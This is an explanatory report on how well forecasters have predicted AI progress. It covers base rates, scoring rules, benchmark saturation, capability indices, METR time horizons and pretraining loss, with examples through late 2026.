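# Trends in AI benchmarks, computing hardware and AI papers, and how well forecasters have predicted them

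## What a base rate is and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI progress means predicting, in numbers that anyone can check later, how fast artificial intelligence and its inputs will advance. Forecasters can work from several long records: the scores of AI systems on standard tests, the amount of computing a dollar buys, the amount of computing used to train large models, and the number of AI papers on arXiv, the open archive where researchers post work before journals publish it. Since about 2019, funders and research institutes have commissioned predictions of how these records would change. The answers to many of those questions are now known, so one can compare the predictions with the results.

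A typical question is what the best score on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, will be a year from now. MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date. A forecaster can assume that the state of the art will stay where it is, or extend the line of past scores by a year. A third method is to reason from causes: which models the laboratories are about to release, how they trained them, and why current models still fail on some problems.

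The first two answers use base rates. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* defines a base rate as a measure of how common something is in a population, or how often an event has occurred over some past period. For a quantity that grows, the equivalent is how fast it has grown, such as points gained per year. Forecasters can use either as a starting point for predicting the next case. The reference class is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the number.

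Psychologists call this habit of starting from similar cases the outside view. Reasoning from the details of the case at hand is the inside view. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two with a 2019 question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of such a missile was in 2017. Across several tournaments, the more accurate forecasters wrote more outside-view explanations. This is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that a shrewd reading of one unusual case will sometimes beat a crude comparison.

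Most cases belong to many reference classes, which often give different base rates. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a Berkeley course on forecasting, asks how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five presidents who had left office by that point in their terms raises the figure to 92%. Mortality tables for a man of 78 give 85%. Biden was still president on the date in question, but that outcome is almost no evidence about which estimate was best. Forecasters can also misuse the freedom to choose a reference class. The chapter cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in 2016 after placing him in a class of candidates who the writer said could never be president.

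In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised looking at more than one reference class and thinking harder if they conflict. Reference classes for a benchmark can easily conflict. Suppose the best score on a test was 25% a year ago and is 40% today. A forecast based on the test's own history would be 55% next year, since it gained 15 points last year. If older mathematics tests typically gained 25 points in the year after reaching 40%, a forecast based on that class would be 65%. If tests of all subjects typically gained 10 points, the forecast would be 50%.

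### Growth rates and ceilings

Whoever extends a trend has to decide what stays constant. For computing power and its price the usual choice is the percentage growth rate, which produces exponential growth and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a quantity doubles every T years, it multiplies by 2^(1/T) each year, so its annual growth is

g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 41% a year, and one that doubles every six months grows 300% a year, which is a fourfold increase. If the annual growth rate is g, the doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so a quantity that grows 26% a year doubles every three years.

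Nothing grows exponentially for ever. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, another chapter from the Berkeley course, recalls that COVID-19 cases in early 2020 were doubling about every four and a half days, a rate that would have infected everyone on Earth within four months. Usually the forecaster has to guess where the limit lies. A test score is easier in this respect, because no system can get more than 100% of the answers right. Here is how four rules extend the invented test, with its rise from 25% to 40%:

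| Rule | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Straight line (15 points a year) | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Exponential (60% growth a year) | 64% | 102% | 164% | 262% |
| Logistic (odds double each year) | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The exponential rule breaks down in the second year. The logistic curve is the standard S-shaped alternative: it starts out close to exponential, is steepest halfway up and flattens towards a ceiling. Its formula is

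s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where s(t) is the score at time t, L the ceiling, m the date at which the score reaches half of L, and k the steepness. With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow exponentially. In the invented test they went from 1:3 to 2:3, so they doubled in a year, and the last row of the table goes on doubling them.

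*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this shape, beyond its convenience. It models a score as roughly proportional to a system's capability when the test is neither far too hard nor far too easy for the system, and as flat at either extreme. If capability rises steadily, the score therefore traces an S over time. The S does not have to run from 0% to 100%, because random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect system below full marks.

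Real records are often too short to show which curve they follow. In the table, the straight line and the logistic curve stay within three points of each other for three years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted both curves and a lopsided S-curve, called a Gompertz curve, to the best-score records of five benchmarks, each with seven to ten data points. The logistic curve fitted best on two benchmarks and the straight line on two others, including MATH. The Gompertz curve fitted best on the fifth, a programming test, but its estimated ceiling was 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

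### Scoring a single forecast

A single number doesn't show how sure a forecaster is, so in most of the studies forecasters give a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster puts a 20% probability on next year's best score on the invented test being between 40% and 50%, 30% on 50% to 60%, 30% on 60% to 70%, 15% on 70% to 80%, and 5% on anything higher. If the probability is spread evenly within each band, the median, which has half the probability on each side, is 60%. The 90% interval leaves out 5% of the probability at each end and runs from 42.5% to 80%.

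A year later, the best score is 74%. The outcome percentile is the share of the forecast's probability that lay below this score. The forecast put 80% of its probability below a score of 70% and 15% in the next band. Since 74% is four tenths of the way through that band, the outcome percentile is 80% plus four tenths of 15%, or 86%. The result was higher than the forecaster expected but well inside the 90% interval.

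A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state the probability they believe. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, show that a rule that simply awards the probability given to whatever happened is not proper. Under that rule, someone who believes that snow has a 60% chance does best by announcing 100%, which raises their expected score from 0.52 to 0.60. The studies of AI forecasts mostly use two proper scoring rules.

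The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For a yes/no question, the best score is 0 and there is no lower limit. *Scores FAQ*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, points out that the rule is lopsided. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. For a quantity, the rule takes the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, and it is convenient to set the scale so that a flat distribution over the question's whole range scores zero. The invented forecaster put 1.5% on each point in the seventies, where a flat forecast from 0 to 100 puts 1%, and so scores ln 1.5, or 0.41.

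A flat forecast can be easy to beat. This one puts 40% of its probability on scores below the existing record, even though a best-so-far score can never go down. If the flat forecast covers only 40 to 100, it puts 1.67% on each point, and the same forecaster scores −0.11, slightly worse than "chance".

A more confident forecast can score higher if the outcome falls in the range it favors, and lower if it doesn't. Suppose a second forecaster puts 90% of the probability between 55 and 65 and spreads the rest evenly over the remainder of 40 to 100. On the 0-to-100 scale, the second forecaster would have scored 2.20 if the outcome had been 62%, twice the first forecaster's 1.10. At 74%, the second forecaster scores −1.61.

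The Brier score, used for yes/no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. On the question "will the best score reach 70%?" the first forecaster's distribution implies a probability of 20%. The best score did reach 70%, so the forecaster's Brier score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the best score had stayed below 70%, the forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.04. LessWrong's *Scoring Rules* notes that the form Glenn Brier published in 1950 adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so Brier scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same form.

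These numbers mean little unless they are compared with another method's results on the same question. The no-change forecast and the extended trend are good baselines because they take almost no effort and require no insight. In the invented case, the median missed by 14 points, the straight line by 19 and no change by 34, so the median beat both baselines despite being clearly too low. Baselines are sometimes harder to beat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), writing about wind speed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call the no-change forecast naive yet surprisingly skilful. *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, compares a crowd's forecasts of 16 metrics with projections from past data. The crowd came closer on only half of the metrics, but its average error was smaller (0.34 against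 0.56) because it won by larger margins than it lost.

### What many forecasts show together

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Over many questions, the percentiles at which outcomes fall should then spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a tenth of outcomes below the 10th percentile, half below the median and nine in ten inside the 90% intervals. A single outcome at the 86th percentile proves nothing about the forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues describe how miscalibration appears in a histogram of outcome percentiles. Outcomes pile up at both ends if the forecast distributions were too narrow, which is overconfidence, and in the middle if they were too wide. A slope towards one side indicates bias.

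Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, uses the slope to test whether forecasters expect too much of AI. When higher numbers mean faster progress, many high percentiles indicate that forecasters were too pessimistic about its speed, and many low percentiles indicate that they were too optimistic. Lower numbers mean progress on some measures, such as perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Prieto reverses these measures before pooling them.

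Small samples limit what such a test can establish. If the questions are independent, an unbiased forecaster would see four out of four outcomes land above the median one time in sixteen by luck. Benchmark questions rarely are independent, because one unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on several benchmarks at once.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who used all current information, with one who ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both produced flat histograms, but the second forecaster's 90% intervals were about 40% wider. Only the log score and similar rules, which reward narrow distributions as well as calibration, ranked the ideal forecaster first.

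### Who makes the forecasts

Studies of AI forecasting often compare superforecasters with domain experts. The term "superforecaster" comes from a geopolitical tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe how the winning team selected the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year and grouped them into elite teams. Some experts had predicted that these forecasters' accuracy would fall back towards the average as their luck changed, but it did not. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Karvetski and colleagues analyse a 2019 tournament from the same sponsor in which only 15 of about 400 questions concerned technology. A strong record in these tournaments is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on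 AI questions, especially those about distant dates.

Domain experts are people whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. Philip Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly on politics and economics. It found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models, which damaged the reputation of experts as forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that the study had promised its experts anonymity and offered no contest to win, so they probably did not forecast as well as they could have.

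Many of the published numbers are group forecasts. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent entries. The Community Prediction is more accurate than most of the individual forecasters because their errors partly cancel. Tetlock's team gained a further 35% in accuracy over plain averaging, largely by moving the combined probability away from 50%, turning an average of 70% into about 80%. The reasoning is that people who reach the same view from different evidence know more together than any one of them does, and a plain average doesn't account for this.

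## How scores on single benchmarks rise and level off

To predict how fast scores will rise on a new benchmark, forecasters can start from how they rose on older ones. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The researchers classified a benchmark's history of scores only if it contained at least five successive record results spread over at least a year. About one in six benchmarks (654) met this requirement, and they yielded 1,079 histories because researchers often score the same benchmark in several ways.

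To compare histories measured in different units, Ott and colleagues carried each record forward until the next one replaced it, rescaled the history so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, and stretched all histories to the same length. A record that went from 20% to 30%, 50% and 60% would become 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar curves near each other, then sorted the results into three groups:

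| Shape | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a stall | 378 | 35% |
| A long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The rescaling discards the level of the scores, so a test on which the best system stalled at 60% looks the same as one on which it stalled at 99%. The second group can therefore include tests that no system has solved. Some stalls happen because systems have reached the test's limit, others because methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest. The first group may also include tests whose scores leveled off soon after the data ended, because any history still climbing at that point counts as continuous growth.

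Papers With Code was also incomplete. Ott and colleagues took 20 benchmarks and read 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a result that was a record at the time, which implies about 291 such papers in the full set. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third of that estimate. Because the estimate is based on only fourteen papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. Missing records make past progress look more sudden than it was, because two small improvements appear as one large one when the record between them is missing.

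The data end in mid-2021 or mid-2022 (the paper gives both dates), before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers then commonly trained or adapted a system for each test. Developers now run one general model on dozens of tests and publish all the scores on the same day, so I don't expect the 43/35/22 split to hold for tests released today.

The third group matters more to a forecaster, because a no-change forecast on those 241 histories would have been very accurate for most of the record and then badly wrong. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on individual tasks was rather unpredictable and usually followed no clear pattern.

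### Seven well-known tests

The table below follows seven benchmarks up to September 2026. Where scores were recorded only occasionally, it gives the latest date on which a system could have first passed the mark, so the actual time taken to reach it may be shorter. The scores for 2025 and early 2026 come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Those for September 2026 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement that compares six models from three companies.

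| Benchmark | First result | Passed 50% | Passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (guess the last word of a passage) | 0.1%, June 2016 | by 2018 (about 2 years) | not by 2020 (GPT-3: 86%) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 44%, September 2020 (GPT-3) | by December 2021 (at most 15 months) | December 2023 (39 months; Gemini Ultra) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9%, March 2021 | June 2022 (15 months) | 2024 (a little over 3 years) |
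| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39%, November 2023 (GPT-4) | March 2024 (4 months; Claude 3 Opus) | 2025 (at most 25 months) |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop) | 12%, April 2024 | by September 2025 (at most 17 months) | not by early 2026 (66%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | under 10%, January 2025 | by September 2026, with tools (at most 20 months) | not by September 2026 (65%, with tools) |
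| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | under 5%, March 2025 | by February 2026 (at most 11 months) | by September 2026 (at most 18 months) |

The times taken to reach 50% are hard to compare because the tests had different starting scores. GPT-4 already scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing earns about 25%, so only 11 more points were needed. Scores on MATH started near zero, and guessing earns almost nothing on that test.

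The climb from 50% to 90%, which is easier to compare, took at least two years on MMLU and about two years on MATH. On ARC-AGI-2, the whole climb from under 5% to over 90% took at most 18 months. Four completed climbs are too few to establish that scores now rise faster, and Humanity's Last Exam is about as old as ARC-AGI-2, yet the best score on it in OpenAI's comparison was still 65%.

MATH also shows that a logistic curve with a fixed steepness can fail to fit scores. The odds of a correct answer rose about fourteenfold in the first 15 months, then about ninefold over roughly the next two years.

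Some published curves show scores relative to a human baseline, which can make models look closer to a perfect score than they are. Stanford HAI describes performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, as rising from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The best raw score in February 2026 was 76.8%.

### The jump on LAMBADA

The rise in the LAMBADA score from 7.3% to 49% within about a year is sometimes cited as a precedent for sudden progress, but it is a weaker one than it seems because the 7.3% didn't come from a language model. It came from a baseline that picked a random capitalised word from the passage, which works occasionally because nearly half the answers are names. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) reports that no language model tested on it scored above 0.1%.

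The models did so badly partly because the test's creators kept only passages on which several simple language models had failed, and which people could complete after reading the whole passage but not after reading the last sentence alone. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, one of the models that scored 0% on LAMBADA guessed 21.9% of the words correctly.

*Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2019) reports how scores on the test changed after that. In 2017 another team treated the test as reading comprehension and had its system choose a word from the passage instead of from the whole vocabulary. This guaranteed failure on the 19% of items whose answer did not appear earlier in the passage, but it raised the score to 49%. Scores then rose more slowly, to 55.7% and 59.2% in 2018 and 63.2% in early 2019, against an estimated 86% for people. Much of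 the jump thus came from noticing that the answer was usually in the passage. Forecasters can still learn from this that a near-zero score may mean nobody has yet found the right way to attempt the task, and that such a score can rise very quickly.

### Guessing the ceiling

Krakauer's curve fits, described earlier, come from a study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer chose between curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. On MMLU, the criterion was 25.9 for the logistic curve and 27.0 for the straight line, nearly a tie. On GPQA Diamond, the values were 16.7 and 29.6, so the trend had clearly begun to curve.

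Even there, the fitted ceiling was too low. Krakauer's curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92%, but by September 2026 all six models in OpenAI's comparison had scored above that, and the best had reached 96.0%. A forecaster who took the ceiling literally would have given scores above 92% zero probability. The estimated ceiling for MMLU, 94%, rests on seven data points and deserves similar caution.

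Krakauer also fitted straight lines to the scores of all the models, including those that didn't set a record. Scores rose by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, so a base rate taken from one test could be wrong by a factor of nearly four on another.

### When a test stops separating models

A benchmark usually stops being useful for comparing models before any model answers every question correctly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) attributes this to the mix of easy and hard questions. Models solve the easy ones first, and those questions then add the same points to every score, so they no longer help compare models. The comparison then depends on a shrinking number of hard questions, and luck on a few of them can change the ranking.

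Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from other widely cited tests. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, they call the benchmark stagnated.

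Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty of that gap:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²), where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

and n is the number of questions. An index near 1 means that the leaders are bunched within the noise. The researchers counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The researchers used √n where the textbook formula divides by n, because a few of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and they did not want these to dominate. The choice greatly affects the index for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. In early 2026 Stanford HAI listed a best score of 91.2% and a fifth-best of 88.6%, which give an index of 0.67, just short of highly saturated. Dividing by n instead makes the gap between those scores more than six standard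 errors wide and the index practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found that this substitution barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but that only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore much more dependable than the headline count of 29.

Larger tests do distinguish models better, but the same formula accounts for part of the reported association between larger tests and lower saturation. For a given gap between the leading models' scores, adding questions automatically lowers the index.

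Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with 55% of those more than five years old saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent associations with saturation. After they accounted for age, the number of citations no longer predicted saturation.

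Many designers keep test questions secret, hoping the tests will last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, which were similar in age, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 tests were private, and a sample that small could easily miss a real benefit. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of comparable age.

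Scores on a stagnant test can start rising again. In slides on the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind it, gives the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a test whose plateau ended after a change in how models worked. By September 2026, five of the models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on it, so the test had become saturated.

### What distorts the base rates

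Published benchmarks tend to cover abilities that models lack but may soon acquire, so their histories probably overstate how fast AI improves at tasks in general. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and considers a new benchmark useless if the best model already scores 80%. It also cites a suggestion by Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. Designers also have reason to avoid tasks that look hopeless, since a test on which nobody improves attracts little attention.

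Choosing questions because current models fail them exaggerates the first gains in another way. Some of those failures are quirks of particular models, so a different model of equal ability will get some of the questions right, and the score will rise without any general progress.

Abandoned tests bias the record too. If a forecaster averages the time to 90% over only the tests on which scores reached that level, the slow ones drop out and progress looks faster than it was. Three of the seven tests in the table have no date for 90%, and forecasters should treat their times so far as lower limits. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, needs more than 20 months. Replacing a test with a new version causes a similar problem. OpenAI's comparison reports a best score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which forecasters cannot add to the history of the original OSWorld.

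Test questions and their answers can also leak into training data, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability. OpenAI was concerned about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on a new one built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drops can't be attributed to leakage alone. Still, the results show that a model can get a perfect score on a benchmark and have plenty of room to improve on the same kind of task.

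Faulty questions instead lower the highest score a model can reach, but estimates of how many there are need care. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on a mathematics portion of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But its chart labels these numbers "Precision@50", which normally means the share of confirmed faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranked as most likely to be faulty. The share in the whole test would then be much lower, which is consistent with models having scored above 90% on GSM8K.

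Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use while answering and on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows both effects. The benchmark is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. In the organisers' standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In a second setup, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level and 99.9% at best. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run, which cost about $26,000.

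The Next Web (2026) reported a rise from the predecessor's 7.8% to 99.9%, a gain of 92 points. Astra's score from the standard setup gives a gain of 55 points. A forecasting question about the best score on ARC-AGI-3 that doesn't specify the setup could therefore have two very different correct answers on the same day.

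## Measures built from many tasks: capability indices, time horizons and pretraining loss

A single test usually tracks progress only briefly, because it soon stops distinguishing the best systems. It also cannot compare systems that are far too weak for it. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

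Several groups have looked for measures that stay useful for longer than a single test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates them by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. OpenAI has published data on how well its models predict text. The recent speed-up appears at different dates in the three records, partly because they cover different stages of building a model.

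### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the index gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic function turns these into a predicted score:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as ability passes that level. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from trivial to very hard. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented test with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

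Only the scores are known, so the researchers use least squares to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict them. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so even models with no benchmark in common can be compared. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so the steady rise in ability over time is not built into the method.

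The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses another scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, but several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

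Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

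The contrast depends partly on the starting date. The slower line begins with GPT-4, which scored 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a trend that starts just after a big jump looks flatter than one that includes it. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures, including the index, and found one in three of them. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

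As of 1 September 2026, the highest value in Epoch AI's data was 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Three other models were within 1.5 points, so it's unclear from the data which was the most capable. The trend line had reached 165 by the end of August, 2.5 points above the record. That gap is about two months of progress, which is too little to call a slowdown. The line reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

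Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on AECI, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, has been 1.9 times as fast since that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up, relative to March 2024 to October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that the same chart shows a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, along with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The difference matters for forecasting because a one-off jump will not recur every year. Anthropic withheld most of the underlying data, so outsiders cannot easily decide between the two explanations.

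### Time horizons

Index points have no meaning outside the index. METR introduced a measure with a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The tasks came from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of 66 new, shorter tasks. They ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work, and nearly all involved software or research.

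METR first pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can. Its contractors average about five years of relevant experience. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

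ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success, t the task's length, α a measure of the model's ability, and β the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, which gives 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These horizons imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

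METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the time a model can work on its own. At the 50% horizon, a model's chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used for comparison are those of newcomers to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often finish sooner.

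### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, though the evidence was weak at the time, with six data points.

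Later models, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, kept to the faster pace. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By then METR was running short of hard tasks, since most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added long tasks and dropped some flawed ones. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models, and most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals.

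*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post written after this update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. It predicted that slower growth would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so fast. Growth had not slowed by late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

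Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings. The two reports are 20 months apart, so this crude calculation gives one doubling every four months, close to METR's figure. But it mixes results from different sets of tasks, as does any claim that the doubling time "fell" from seven months to 3.6. The tasks and the choice of starting date could each account for some of the change. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the January switch left most individual horizons roughly unchanged.

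### Pretraining loss

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. They then train the resulting base model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. OpenAI's record covers only base models.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then averages the results. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.07. The loss is the log score from the first section with its sign reversed, so lower is better. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 2.9, so the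 model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki argues that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, that progress at this explains much of the progress in AI, and that developers could use the measure as a common basis for safety standards. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). The typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

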